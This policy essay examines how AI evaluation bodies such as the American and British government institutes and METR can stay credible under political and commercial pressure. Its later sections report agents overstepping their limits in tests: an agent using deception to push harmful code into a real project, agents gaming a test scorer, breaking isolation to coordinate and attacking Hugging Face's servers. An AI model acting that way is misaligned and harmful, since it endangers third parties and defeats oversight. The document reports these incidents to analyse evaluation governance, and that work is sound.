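# Keeping AI safety evaluation bodies credible once their verdicts carry regulatory weight

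## What AI evaluation bodies do, and what changes when a verdict can stop a release

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards withstand people who try to break them. Most public concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about their developers, the companies that train and release them. An evaluation body is a public or private organisation that tests models it did not build and reports what it finds. For most of the field's short history, these reports had no legal force. Laws and bills of 2026 would let these reports delay or block a release. AI evaluators would then have a role like the one drug reviewers and air pollution advisers have had for decades, in which their technical findings help decide what others may sell or emit.

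### How an evaluation works

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the first year of testing at the British government's AI Security Institute, describes four main methods. In the cheapest, automated evaluation, the model answers a bank of questions or attempts longer tasks, and a second language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent evaluations give the model software tools and leave it to work through many steps alone, for instance to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities and for ways past its safeguards. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

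The institute (UK AISI) planned to run these evaluations in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days and produce a report within two weeks. Worrying results would trigger another week or two of partly manual work, and a large jump in capability would trigger full red teaming over several weeks.

Testers see only the capabilities they can draw out of a model, and a user who writes cleverer prompts, trains the model further or gives it better tools may draw out more. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out everything a motivated person could. Finding a dangerous capability is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none, which is what a pass relies on.

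Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Government institutes test models before release, mainly for national security risks. The American institute, in the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Non-profits such as METR and a number of commercial firms do much of the remaining testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed this outside testing as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. System cards often left out the methods, and some did not name the evaluator.

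Brundage and colleagues say a good report states its scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them, any recommendations, and a level of assurance, meaning how much the evaluator had to take on trust. They propose four levels. At the lowest, a team works for some weeks, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and takes the developer's statements largely at face value. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the second level, which costs $1 million or more, evaluators spend months gathering their own evidence. They might report that they reproduced the developer's internal tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. The third level would catch most concealment, and the fourth would also catch determined deception. Brundage and colleagues judged neither of these feasible yet, and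 called the lowest level the peak of current practice.

Evaluators have been reluctant to call their results certificates. The AI Security Institute thought the science "too nascent" for that. Rob Reich, a political philosopher who worked at the American institute until January 2025, worried that outsiders would read its tests as a stamp of safety. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalled that staff always took pains to deny that they ran a certification agency. If a law makes release depend on a favourable finding, evaluators will have to issue something very close to the certificate they have declined to give.

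### The ladder of regulatory weight

A finding's regulatory weight is its effect on whether a product may go on sale. A finding has the least weight when an evaluator tests a model that anyone can use and publishes its opinion.

Voluntary testing before release is one step up. The developer gives evaluators access to an unreleased model, receives the results, and decides what to fix and when to launch. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a framework of this kind for models' hacking abilities in August 2026. A month later it had still not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers can also withhold access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that UK AISI would not get access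 to the two companies' new models.

A required audit removes that choice. The law obliges the developer to submit to outside examination, but does not make release depend on the result. The European Union's AI Office has some of the powers needed for such audits. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, explains that the office can request information from developers and impose sanctions, while institutes elsewhere have mostly relied on voluntary access.

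The binding gate is at the top. A product may not pass it without a favourable finding or a decision based on one. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for considering such a regime for frontier AI, and lists work governments would have to finish before it could function. Other industries mostly built their gates after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues cite the example of American drug makers, which have needed approval before sale only since a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

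An evaluator can err by passing a dangerous model or by failing an acceptable one. Who pays depends on the step.

| Step | A wrong pass costs | A wrong fail costs |
|---|---|---|
| Published opinion | Users who relied on it, though the model was on sale anyway | The developer some reputation, which a rebuttal may repair; the evaluator likewise |
| Voluntary testing | The public, if the developer skips a fix it would otherwise have made | The developer, in delay and needless safeguards; the evaluator, if the developer stays away next time |
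| Required audit | Customers, investors and insurers who judged the risk by the audit, and the people harmed | The developer, in lost contracts, dearer insurance or an enforcement case |
| Binding gate | The public; the agency that approved the model; other developers, if trust in the whole industry falls | The developer, in lost sales; users, in benefits that come late or never |

When a verdict can stop a release, a wrong fail does much more harm, and that harm falls on one company that knows at once what it has lost. Delay is more harmful for a model than for a bridge, because a model is soon outdated. Brundage and colleagues stop counting a model as frontier once it trails the best by more than a year, so a six-month delay takes up a large part of its useful life. The harm from a wrong pass is spread over people who may never learn that an evaluator could have prevented it. In ordinary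 times, evaluators therefore probably face more pressure to pass a model than to fail it. After a visible disaster the pressure may well reverse, since the official who signed the approval can be blamed for it.

### Where the pressure comes from

The developer has the most direct means of influencing an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues point out that it controls access to the model, sometimes pays the evaluator, and can substantially influence when a test happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. They also cite Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses showed what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an AI evaluator that relies on their fees has the same dependence from the start.

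Officials above a public body control its budget, its leadership and often its existence. Congress never authorised or funded the American institute in its original form. Reich, whose salary was paid by Stanford, described it as running on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Rival developers also apply pressure, because they gain from every week a competitor's model spends waiting. Developers that submit to testing bear costs that those who refuse can avoid. Campaigners may want a model to fail as much as its developer wants it to pass, and can produce their own assessments.

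An evaluator's job prospects can also influence a verdict, even if the company makes no threats. Few people can do this work, and the companies under test hire from the same small pool as the institutes that test them, so an evaluator may expect to apply for a job at a company they are testing. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves between evaluators and companies, in both directions. The long-run danger is capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees.

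### Why a sound finding can still fail to persuade

David Cash and colleagues studied why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. Their article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), distinguishes three qualities that people often confuse. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), a companion working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, defines them at length. Credibility is whether someone perceives information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Salience is how relevant the information is to a choice that person faces, including whether it arrives in time. Legitimacy is whether the person sees the process as unbiased, fair and properly attentive to the interests at stake.

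Each audience judges all three qualities for itself, so a developer and a campaigner can read the same report and disagree on every one. Most readers cannot check the science, so they judge credibility by who took part, how the work was done, and whether the organisation has been right before. A shortfall in any one quality can be enough for a finding to be disregarded. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the governments it was meant for largely ignored because it answered questions they had not asked. Improving one quality can also weaken another. Involving decision-makers early makes the work more relevant to them, but can make it look politically influenced.

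When a verdict can legally stop a release, nobody can ignore it. People can still challenge whether the finding is sound and whether the process was fair, and those who stand to lose now have every reason to challenge both.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, gave the standard description of this kind of contest. *The Fifth Branch* (1990) treated science advisers as a fifth branch of government and introduced the term "regulatory science" for the knowledge they use. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993) compared it with ordinary research. Researchers look for original results, have no fixed deadline and answer to professional peers. Regulatory scientists inform a policy decision on a legal timetable, often rely on unpublished studies, and answer to legislators, courts and the press. Their questions cross disciplines, so experts lack a shared standard of good work,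 and they disagree in good faith about which error they would rather risk. A sceptic can almost always say that more research would help. AI evaluation has these features in strong form, because its methods are young, its data are confidential, and it faces a launch date with a great deal of money at stake.

Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, is her example of how badly this can go. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that it posed a significant cancer risk. The agency's outside scientific panel judged that all the animal studies behind that conclusion were flawed, so the agency asked the manufacturer for more tests instead of acting. Those tests apparently confirmed the danger. Environmentalists suspected that industry had captured the panel. A campaign group published its own alarming assessment, and the public believed it. The manufacturer withdrew the product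 under consumer pressure.

An expert panel reviewed sulfites, food preservatives that had caused fatal allergic reactions, for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and held a public meeting on its draft. After hearing from consumers, industry and scientists, the panel changed its mind about warning labels and recommended banning sulfites in some foods. The FDA followed the advice and met no serious opposition. Jasanoff concludes that advisers do better when they negotiate with the interested parties than when they act as judges, provided their role stays institutionally separate from the policy-maker's.

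Four case histories give only limited support for this, and they do not fit AI well. The food industry was one of several groups heard at a meeting on sulfites, whereas an AI developer holds most of the evidence about its model and sometimes funds the test. The AI Security Institute listed both independence from developers and "constructive" partnership with them as benefits of outside testing. These are easy to combine while the developer has the final say, but much harder once the evaluator can stop a release.

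### Four protections, and one law that supplies some of them

Procedural transparency means requiring an evaluator to make its methods, evidence, votes and findings public. Membership rules set who may serve, which interests disqualify someone, how long members stay and who can remove them. Funding independence means that neither the evaluated party nor an official displeased by a finding can cut the evaluator's income. Peer review means that other experts scrutinize a finding before it is final.

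The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is the best-known attempt to write some of this into general law. Congress passed it after finding that panels of outside advisers had multiplied without consistent or open procedures. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, set out how it works:

- **Balance.** Membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view it represents and the functions the committee performs.
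- **Open meetings.** Committees must give public notice, admit the public and keep records that anyone can inspect. An agency head who closes a meeting must give reasons in writing.
- **Charters.** No committee may meet until it has a charter on file that defines its mission and duties. The agency must file the charter again every two years.

The committee only advises, and federal officials make the final decision. A federal officer calls each meeting, approves the agenda and must attend.

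The Act has strong transparency rules but does little to protect committees from being shut down. Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, the agency head chooses the members and the agency supplies the support. Statutes required 58% of the 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year. Committees that agencies set up at their own discretion are easier to end, and a 2019 executive order directed agencies to terminate at least a third of them. The Act also does not cover bodies made up wholly of federal employees, so it seems to exclude a government institute whose own staff test AI models. Even Reich, who was on loan from a university, counted as a full-time federal employee.

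### When a protection has held

A protection held if, under pressure, the finding reached the public and the decision-maker unaltered, and the body could still produce the next one. The test requires pressure because a rule that nobody has had a reason to break is untested. With AI, a full public report might teach an attacker how to exploit a weakness, so Brundage and colleagues would have evaluators publish a redacted version and give the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A protection can still pass the test if the evaluator removes instructions for exploiting the weakness, but not if anyone removes or softens the conclusion. Outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened unless someone independent sees both versions.

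An evaluation body's findings can be undermined in three ways, each calling for a different remedy. Someone may alter or withhold a finding, a decision-maker may override it, or officials may replace the body's members or withdraw its funding, so that the next finding is made by different people or not at all.

An evaluator has not failed if officials openly override its finding and give their reasons. When the FDA reviewed the sweetener aspartame, a board of three scientists concluded that only further testing could settle whether it caused brain tumours. The agency approved certain uses without waiting for those tests. Whether or not that was wise, the board's role was advisory, and critics could cite its conclusion against the agency. Officials who overrule a finding by misdescribing it, or without admitting that they have overruled it, are closer to altering it.

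The test does not check whether the finding was right. The Alar panel's advice reached the agency intact, and the agency followed it, to its later embarrassment. The test also rarely detects capture. An evaluator who softens a report in the first draft leaves no altered text to discover, so the softening can be caught only if someone else repeats the measurement.

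## The American and British government institutes that test AI models

The United States and Britain each set up a government institute to test frontier models in November 2023, and at first the two worked closely together. In April 2024 they agreed to share research, staff and access to models. By the end of that year they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results, according to the list of posts on UK AISI's blog. Neither institute has the legal power to stop a release. By late 2026 the British institute was still publishing unflattering findings about named models, while the American one had stopped publishing its research.

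### Three names and no permanent head

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute at President Joe Biden's direction and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as cover for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He said the center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in AI. Those jobs are awkward to combine because an evaluator charged with promoting an industry has a reason to judge it leniently.

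According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the center kept evaluating models and published an assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although it had been expected to turn from safety towards acceleration. Its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), dates from September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and on 29 September he issued an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

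The changes of leadership did more damage than the changes of name. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director and lost the post four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House had stepped in, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. If so, officials removed the head of a testing body partly because he had worked for one of the companies it tests. A conflict-of-interest rule could have legitimately kept him out of the post if officials had applied it before the appointment and to former staff of every developer. Such a rule would also have covered Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, who used to work at OpenAI.

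Chris Fall took over and resigned after a few months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the center still had no permanent head. The director of NIST was filling in.

The AP put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer calculated about $15 million for 2026 by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and estimated British funding at almost six times its American total. Both estimates imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff. The whole American appropriation would pay for at most ten audits a year at Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance, leaving nothing for research or for testing foreign models.

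### The halt in publication

In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the center's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. The center's public reports on its model reviews stopped in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause the reports while agencies carried out a new executive order.

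That reason would have justified a short pause. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up its testing arrangements, and the White House finalised the framework that month. In September the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could read neither the center's results nor the rules for producing them. In November the AP found that the center was still not publishing. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

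The first objection on record from Congress came from Ted Budd, a North Carolina senator from the president's own Republican Party. On 30 June he wrote to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that publication was useful to the country because other researchers build on the center's work, and because its findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them. He accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) should handle some of the testing, and asked only that officials let the center publish "to the extent possible". According to the AP, wider questions from Congress about the missing reports came in August. By then OpenAI,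 whose models the center tests, had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

At least one finding was published despite the halt. In July, UK AISI posted a joint assessment with the American center, which concluded that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. The result was welcome in Washington, but it may have appeared only because the British institute had its own right to publish, and one case doesn't show that officials were choosing which results to release. Still, a halt with exceptions for good news would hurt the center's credibility more than complete silence, because each time a result appeared, readers would have to wonder what else the center had found.

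Nobody has produced evidence that an official altered any of the center's findings. But a protection also fails if findings are withheld, and the record is fairly clear that the center's findings stopped reaching the public after it came under pressure.

### What the June 2026 order requires

Trump signed the order behind the pause on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had called too dangerous for public release, partly prompted the order, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

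The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up the review in stages:

- The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations.
- The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
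- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other "trusted partners", outside organisations that get it early.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the early-access stage, so a developer that takes part in full might launch to the public well over a month after handing over the model. Press accounts often missed this distinction and described the process as a 30-day review before release.

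Every step that involves a developer is optional. The order sets no penalty for refusing and no consequence for a bad result, and one clause states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order also gives the civilian testers a small role and never names CAISI. The commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is to be consulted about the framework but is not among those named for consultation on the threshold. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not commit them to telling the public anything.

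### Voluntary on paper

Some accounts of American policy in 2026 describe something closer to an approval system. Transformer reported that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took a model offline, and that it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. This is consistent with the June order being voluntary, because the government has other powers over the same companies and has used them. A developer that has seen a competitor lose market access has a strong reason to volunteer.

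In practice, the arrangement is optional for a model that worries nobody, but close to an approval requirement for one that alarms the White House. There is no dependable connection between the decision and a test. The Commerce Department, which includes the center, formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable. But according to Transformer, the outcome came from a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. The center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results apparently had little effect.

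This account depends partly on anonymous sources and on other outlets' reporting, so the details may be wrong. If the outline is right, the United States has been able to block models without an evaluator's finding against them. A developer blocked because of a finding can dispute it, ask for the evidence or request a retest. A developer blocked after a contest among presidential advisers has no finding to challenge, and its obvious remedy is to seek more influential allies. The public cannot tell whether a model was allowed back because somebody fixed it or because somebody lobbied for it.

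### A closer tie to the White House

The administration responded to the center's weak position by bringing its leaders closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both of them to co-manage the center. Budd's letter asking for publication to resume had therefore gone to people who may already have had a say in that decision.

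In the AP's November story, two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that the center's officials had recently been "asked to informally report" to a White House office. Informal reporting is harder to oversee than formal reporting because if a White House official asks a tester to reconsider a paragraph, there may be no order to disclose and no document for Congress to request.

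Critics told the AP they feared that politics would influence decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings out of deference to the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests and its cuts to agencies undermined trust in its capacity to oversee AI. Burns's removal and the publication halt both support the critics. Both happened while the testing center still answered, at least formally, to the Commerce Department, so organisational distance had not protected it.

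Others think the tie could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. The Mythos episode supports this argument, because even independent testers can't do much good if their results reach the deciding officials late or not at all. There is less evidence of the promised money, as the AP's figure in November was still $10 million.

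Both readings could be correct, because they concern different audiences. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the move could make the center's work more salient to the president's staff but less legitimate to almost everyone else. The center's publications would do much to show which effect is stronger. If its reports resume and some of them embarrass the administration or a favoured company, the critics' fears will look overdone. Until then, outsiders who accept the hopeful reading have to take a great deal on trust.

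The White House's new Super Intelligence Force makes the chain of command harder to follow. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says the Force's job is to carry out a September accord with six frontier developers. Under the plan, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Trump has also made Clayton the administration's AI "czar" to coordinate federal work on the technology. CAISSI reportedly answers to Kratsios and Cairncross, so the Force's control over the center looks indirect for now, though it could increase through Clayton's coordinating role. The Force could also affect the center if an industry body took over work that the center might otherwise have done.

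### Britain's institute and its voluntary access

UK AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no power to impose decisions on companies or the rest of government. Like its American counterpart, it appears to depend on continuing political support, and a future government could presumably shrink or redirect it. The difference so far is that British ministers have funded it and let it publish.

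The British AI Security Institute tests what developers agree to show it. A commentary from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, says the institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access to models before deployment. It also says the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, up from the four whose results it had reported in its first year. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. Its testers also found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. This admiring account was written by a Google policy fellow, and Google is one of the companies the institute tests. Some independent support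 comes from Transformer, which found that the developers' own documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American one.

This is voluntary testing at its best, and it lasts as long as developers value the free expert help. The September reports that Anthropic and OpenAI might withhold new models suggest that access can quickly become uncertain, even when no verdict can reduce their sales.

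The institute publishes substantial results on its blog. In 2026 these included a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and evaluations of the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute also gives away its main testing software, Inspect, so other evaluators can build and run comparable tests.

It is harder to measure how much the AI Security Institute withholds. The titles and summaries on its blog name only about a dozen models, though it has tested more than 30. Findings on the others may appear in pooled studies, such as its report on trends across two years of evaluations, or in a developer's system card, where the developer decides how to present them. Some secrecy is unavoidable because, as the institute has explained, detailed work on how a model could cause harm often needs highly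 sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. But outsiders cannot tell whether a particular omission protects the public or preserves a developer's goodwill.

The British institute is also close to its head of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and an interim director appointed in September 2025 came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Critics of CAISI's new reporting line would recognise the risk. But the British institute has still steadily reported adverse findings, which suggests that closeness to government leaders does less harm when the evaluator can still speak in public.

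### An evaluator reports its own failure

In July 2026 the institute had to decide what to say about a failure in its own testing. It was running a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network, 122 times across seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it had left the agents with access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff then found that an agent had tried to get harmful code into a real open-source software project and had used deception to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code.

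Staff shut down the runs within an hour of the alert. They later counted 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no evidence of real-world harm but, according to the report, several cases came close, and avoiding harm depended on an attentive person.

The institute made this public on 4 August, one week after the alert. Before publishing, it told the affected software platform, GitHub, and contacted other affected parties. It also said that it intended to have the non-profit METR conduct an outside review. The report is specific about the institute's own mistakes:

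- Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.
- No monitoring was built to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring caught the problem afterwards.
- In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended task.
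- Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

Parts of the report are more favourable to the institute, which calls itself a capable organisation with strong safety practices and stresses that its own procedures uncovered the problem. It describes the setting as a "controlled evaluation", which is generous given that agents were contacting strangers over the internet. Containment came an hour after the alert, but the behaviour began on 25 July and had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

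The institute deserves less credit for the disclosure than it would if it could have kept quiet. The harmful code was on a public project, the maintainer had seen it, and GitHub and two developers would have learned of the problem sooner or later. An evaluator in that position has a selfish reason to speak first. The institute's reports of failures that outsiders were unlikely to discover are better evidence of its habits. In April 2026 it reported that an AI agent in one of its test environments had worked out which organisation was running it and identified a human operator, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, a week before the alert, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, an uncomfortable admission for a testing body to make about its own measurements.

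After its first report, the institute published an update on its security changes on 1 October and a study of the model's behaviour on 23 October. AISI (2026) calls the incident serious and says evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, which makes containment the evaluator's duty. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most marked in Mythos 5.

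The British institute published evidence against both its own prompts and Anthropic's model, although it could have blamed only the prompts to please Anthropic or only the model to protect itself. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic released the same day, reports unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. This matches the institute's total of ten once the single OpenAI run is added. Two accounts from parties with opposite reasons to shift the blame are more reassuring than one, but Anthropic was involved in the incident, so its analysis can't replace the outside review.

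### Scores on the four protections

The scores below cover both what each body's rules guarantee and what has happened so far.

| Protection | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural transparency | Weak: officials halted its reports, and the testing framework is unpublished | Fairly strong in practice: regular adverse findings and open test software, but partial coverage of the models tested |
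| Membership rules | Weak: a director removed after four days, then no permanent head | Uncertain: no comparable removal, but senior staff have close government ties |
| Funding independence | Partial: developers do not pay for it, but officials and Congress control a small budget | Partial: a much larger public budget, but ministers control it and developers control access |
| Peer review | Weak: outside experts have little chance to check classified tests | Partial: some outside scrutiny, mostly after publication |

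The two institutes' funding scores are closer than their budgets would suggest. Public funding protects both from the most direct form of pressure, a developer that stops paying, but leaves them exposed to a displeased government. Britain's larger budget buys better tests but doesn't by itself make its institute more independent. Both institutes need access to unreleased models as much as they need income, and a developer can end an evaluation by withholding that access, just as a funder could by withholding money.

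UK AISI benefits when other people can review its work. One of its studies of AI persuasion appeared in the journal *Science*, and its joint tests with the American center let each team see the other's methods. The teams can see less of each other's methods as American testing becomes classified. The tests that matter most for a release are the hardest to review before anyone acts on them, because they are done under deadline on a model that few outsiders can use.

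The British institute's greater transparency rests mostly on custom. It has published because its leaders wanted to and ministers let it. The American center did the same until June 2026, when it stopped, reportedly because officials told it to.

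## Private AI evaluators that depend on the companies they test

The companies that a private AI evaluator tests have several ways to silence it, while a White House official would have few. The evaluator generally has no legal right to see an unreleased model, so it needs the developer's consent to start each project and the developer's cooperation until the results are out. The best-documented case is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Because METR refuses money from AI companies, its work gives a fair idea of how much pressure remains when companies don't pay their evaluators.

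### What only the developer can supply

Evaluators need more than an ordinary customer's access to answer many of the questions a regulator would ask. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the working a model writes out before it acts. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's questions can offer an older model, a shorter visit or a narrower set of records instead of refusing outright, and there is usually an innocent reason for each. Even with generous access, an honest evaluator can be wrong, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently during them.

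Developers can also influence testing through the computing credits they give evaluators. Testing agents uses enormous numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to bill for their models. Free credits save the evaluator money, but the developer also sets a rate limit, the number of tokens it will process for one user each minute. If the limit is low, the evaluator can run out of time long before it runs out of credits, so the developer can restrict testing without refusing any request.

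Before evaluators see confidential material, they usually agree to let the developer check what they publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review, which was written for METR, or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect what reviewers write, because they know they need the company's approval.

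Evaluators also want companies to invite them back. METR's *Updates* lists eight tests and reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring systems between March and November 2026, and such work is hard to do without the company's help. A company that resents one report can be slow to arrange the next evaluation, and outsiders would see only a gap in the list.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

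In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reported that METR responded by proposing that companies log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. METR published the proposal on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

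METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to trick the test's automatic scorer. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

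OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable, but it was also the one most likely to produce a mitigating answer, and it produced one. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

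The agreement excluded a good deal:

- the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned fixes

METR's findings therefore describe in detail what the agents did in one week of July, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether OpenAI should have prevented that behavior or has since fixed its cause. OpenAI could limit the findings in this way just by agreeing to some questions and not others, without falsifying or hiding anything.

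OpenAI gave METR more access than it had promised. The original plan was a two-day visit, but after METR complained that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice. The first set of about 285 agent transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later added an overlapping set of 1,196 from a simpler, broader search. METR said the extra data greatly strengthened its report. A company that wanted only the appearance of an inquiry could have stopped after the first visit.

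METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes this as OpenAI paying for an inquiry into its own agents. That is fair, but the money is probably the least worrying part, because METR could have bought the credits itself. It had announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and the credits were worth around half of one per cent of that. But METR couldn't have bought the special access OpenAI gave it on the open market. OpenAI raised METR's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits, and switched off misuse filters that had been blocking the analysis.

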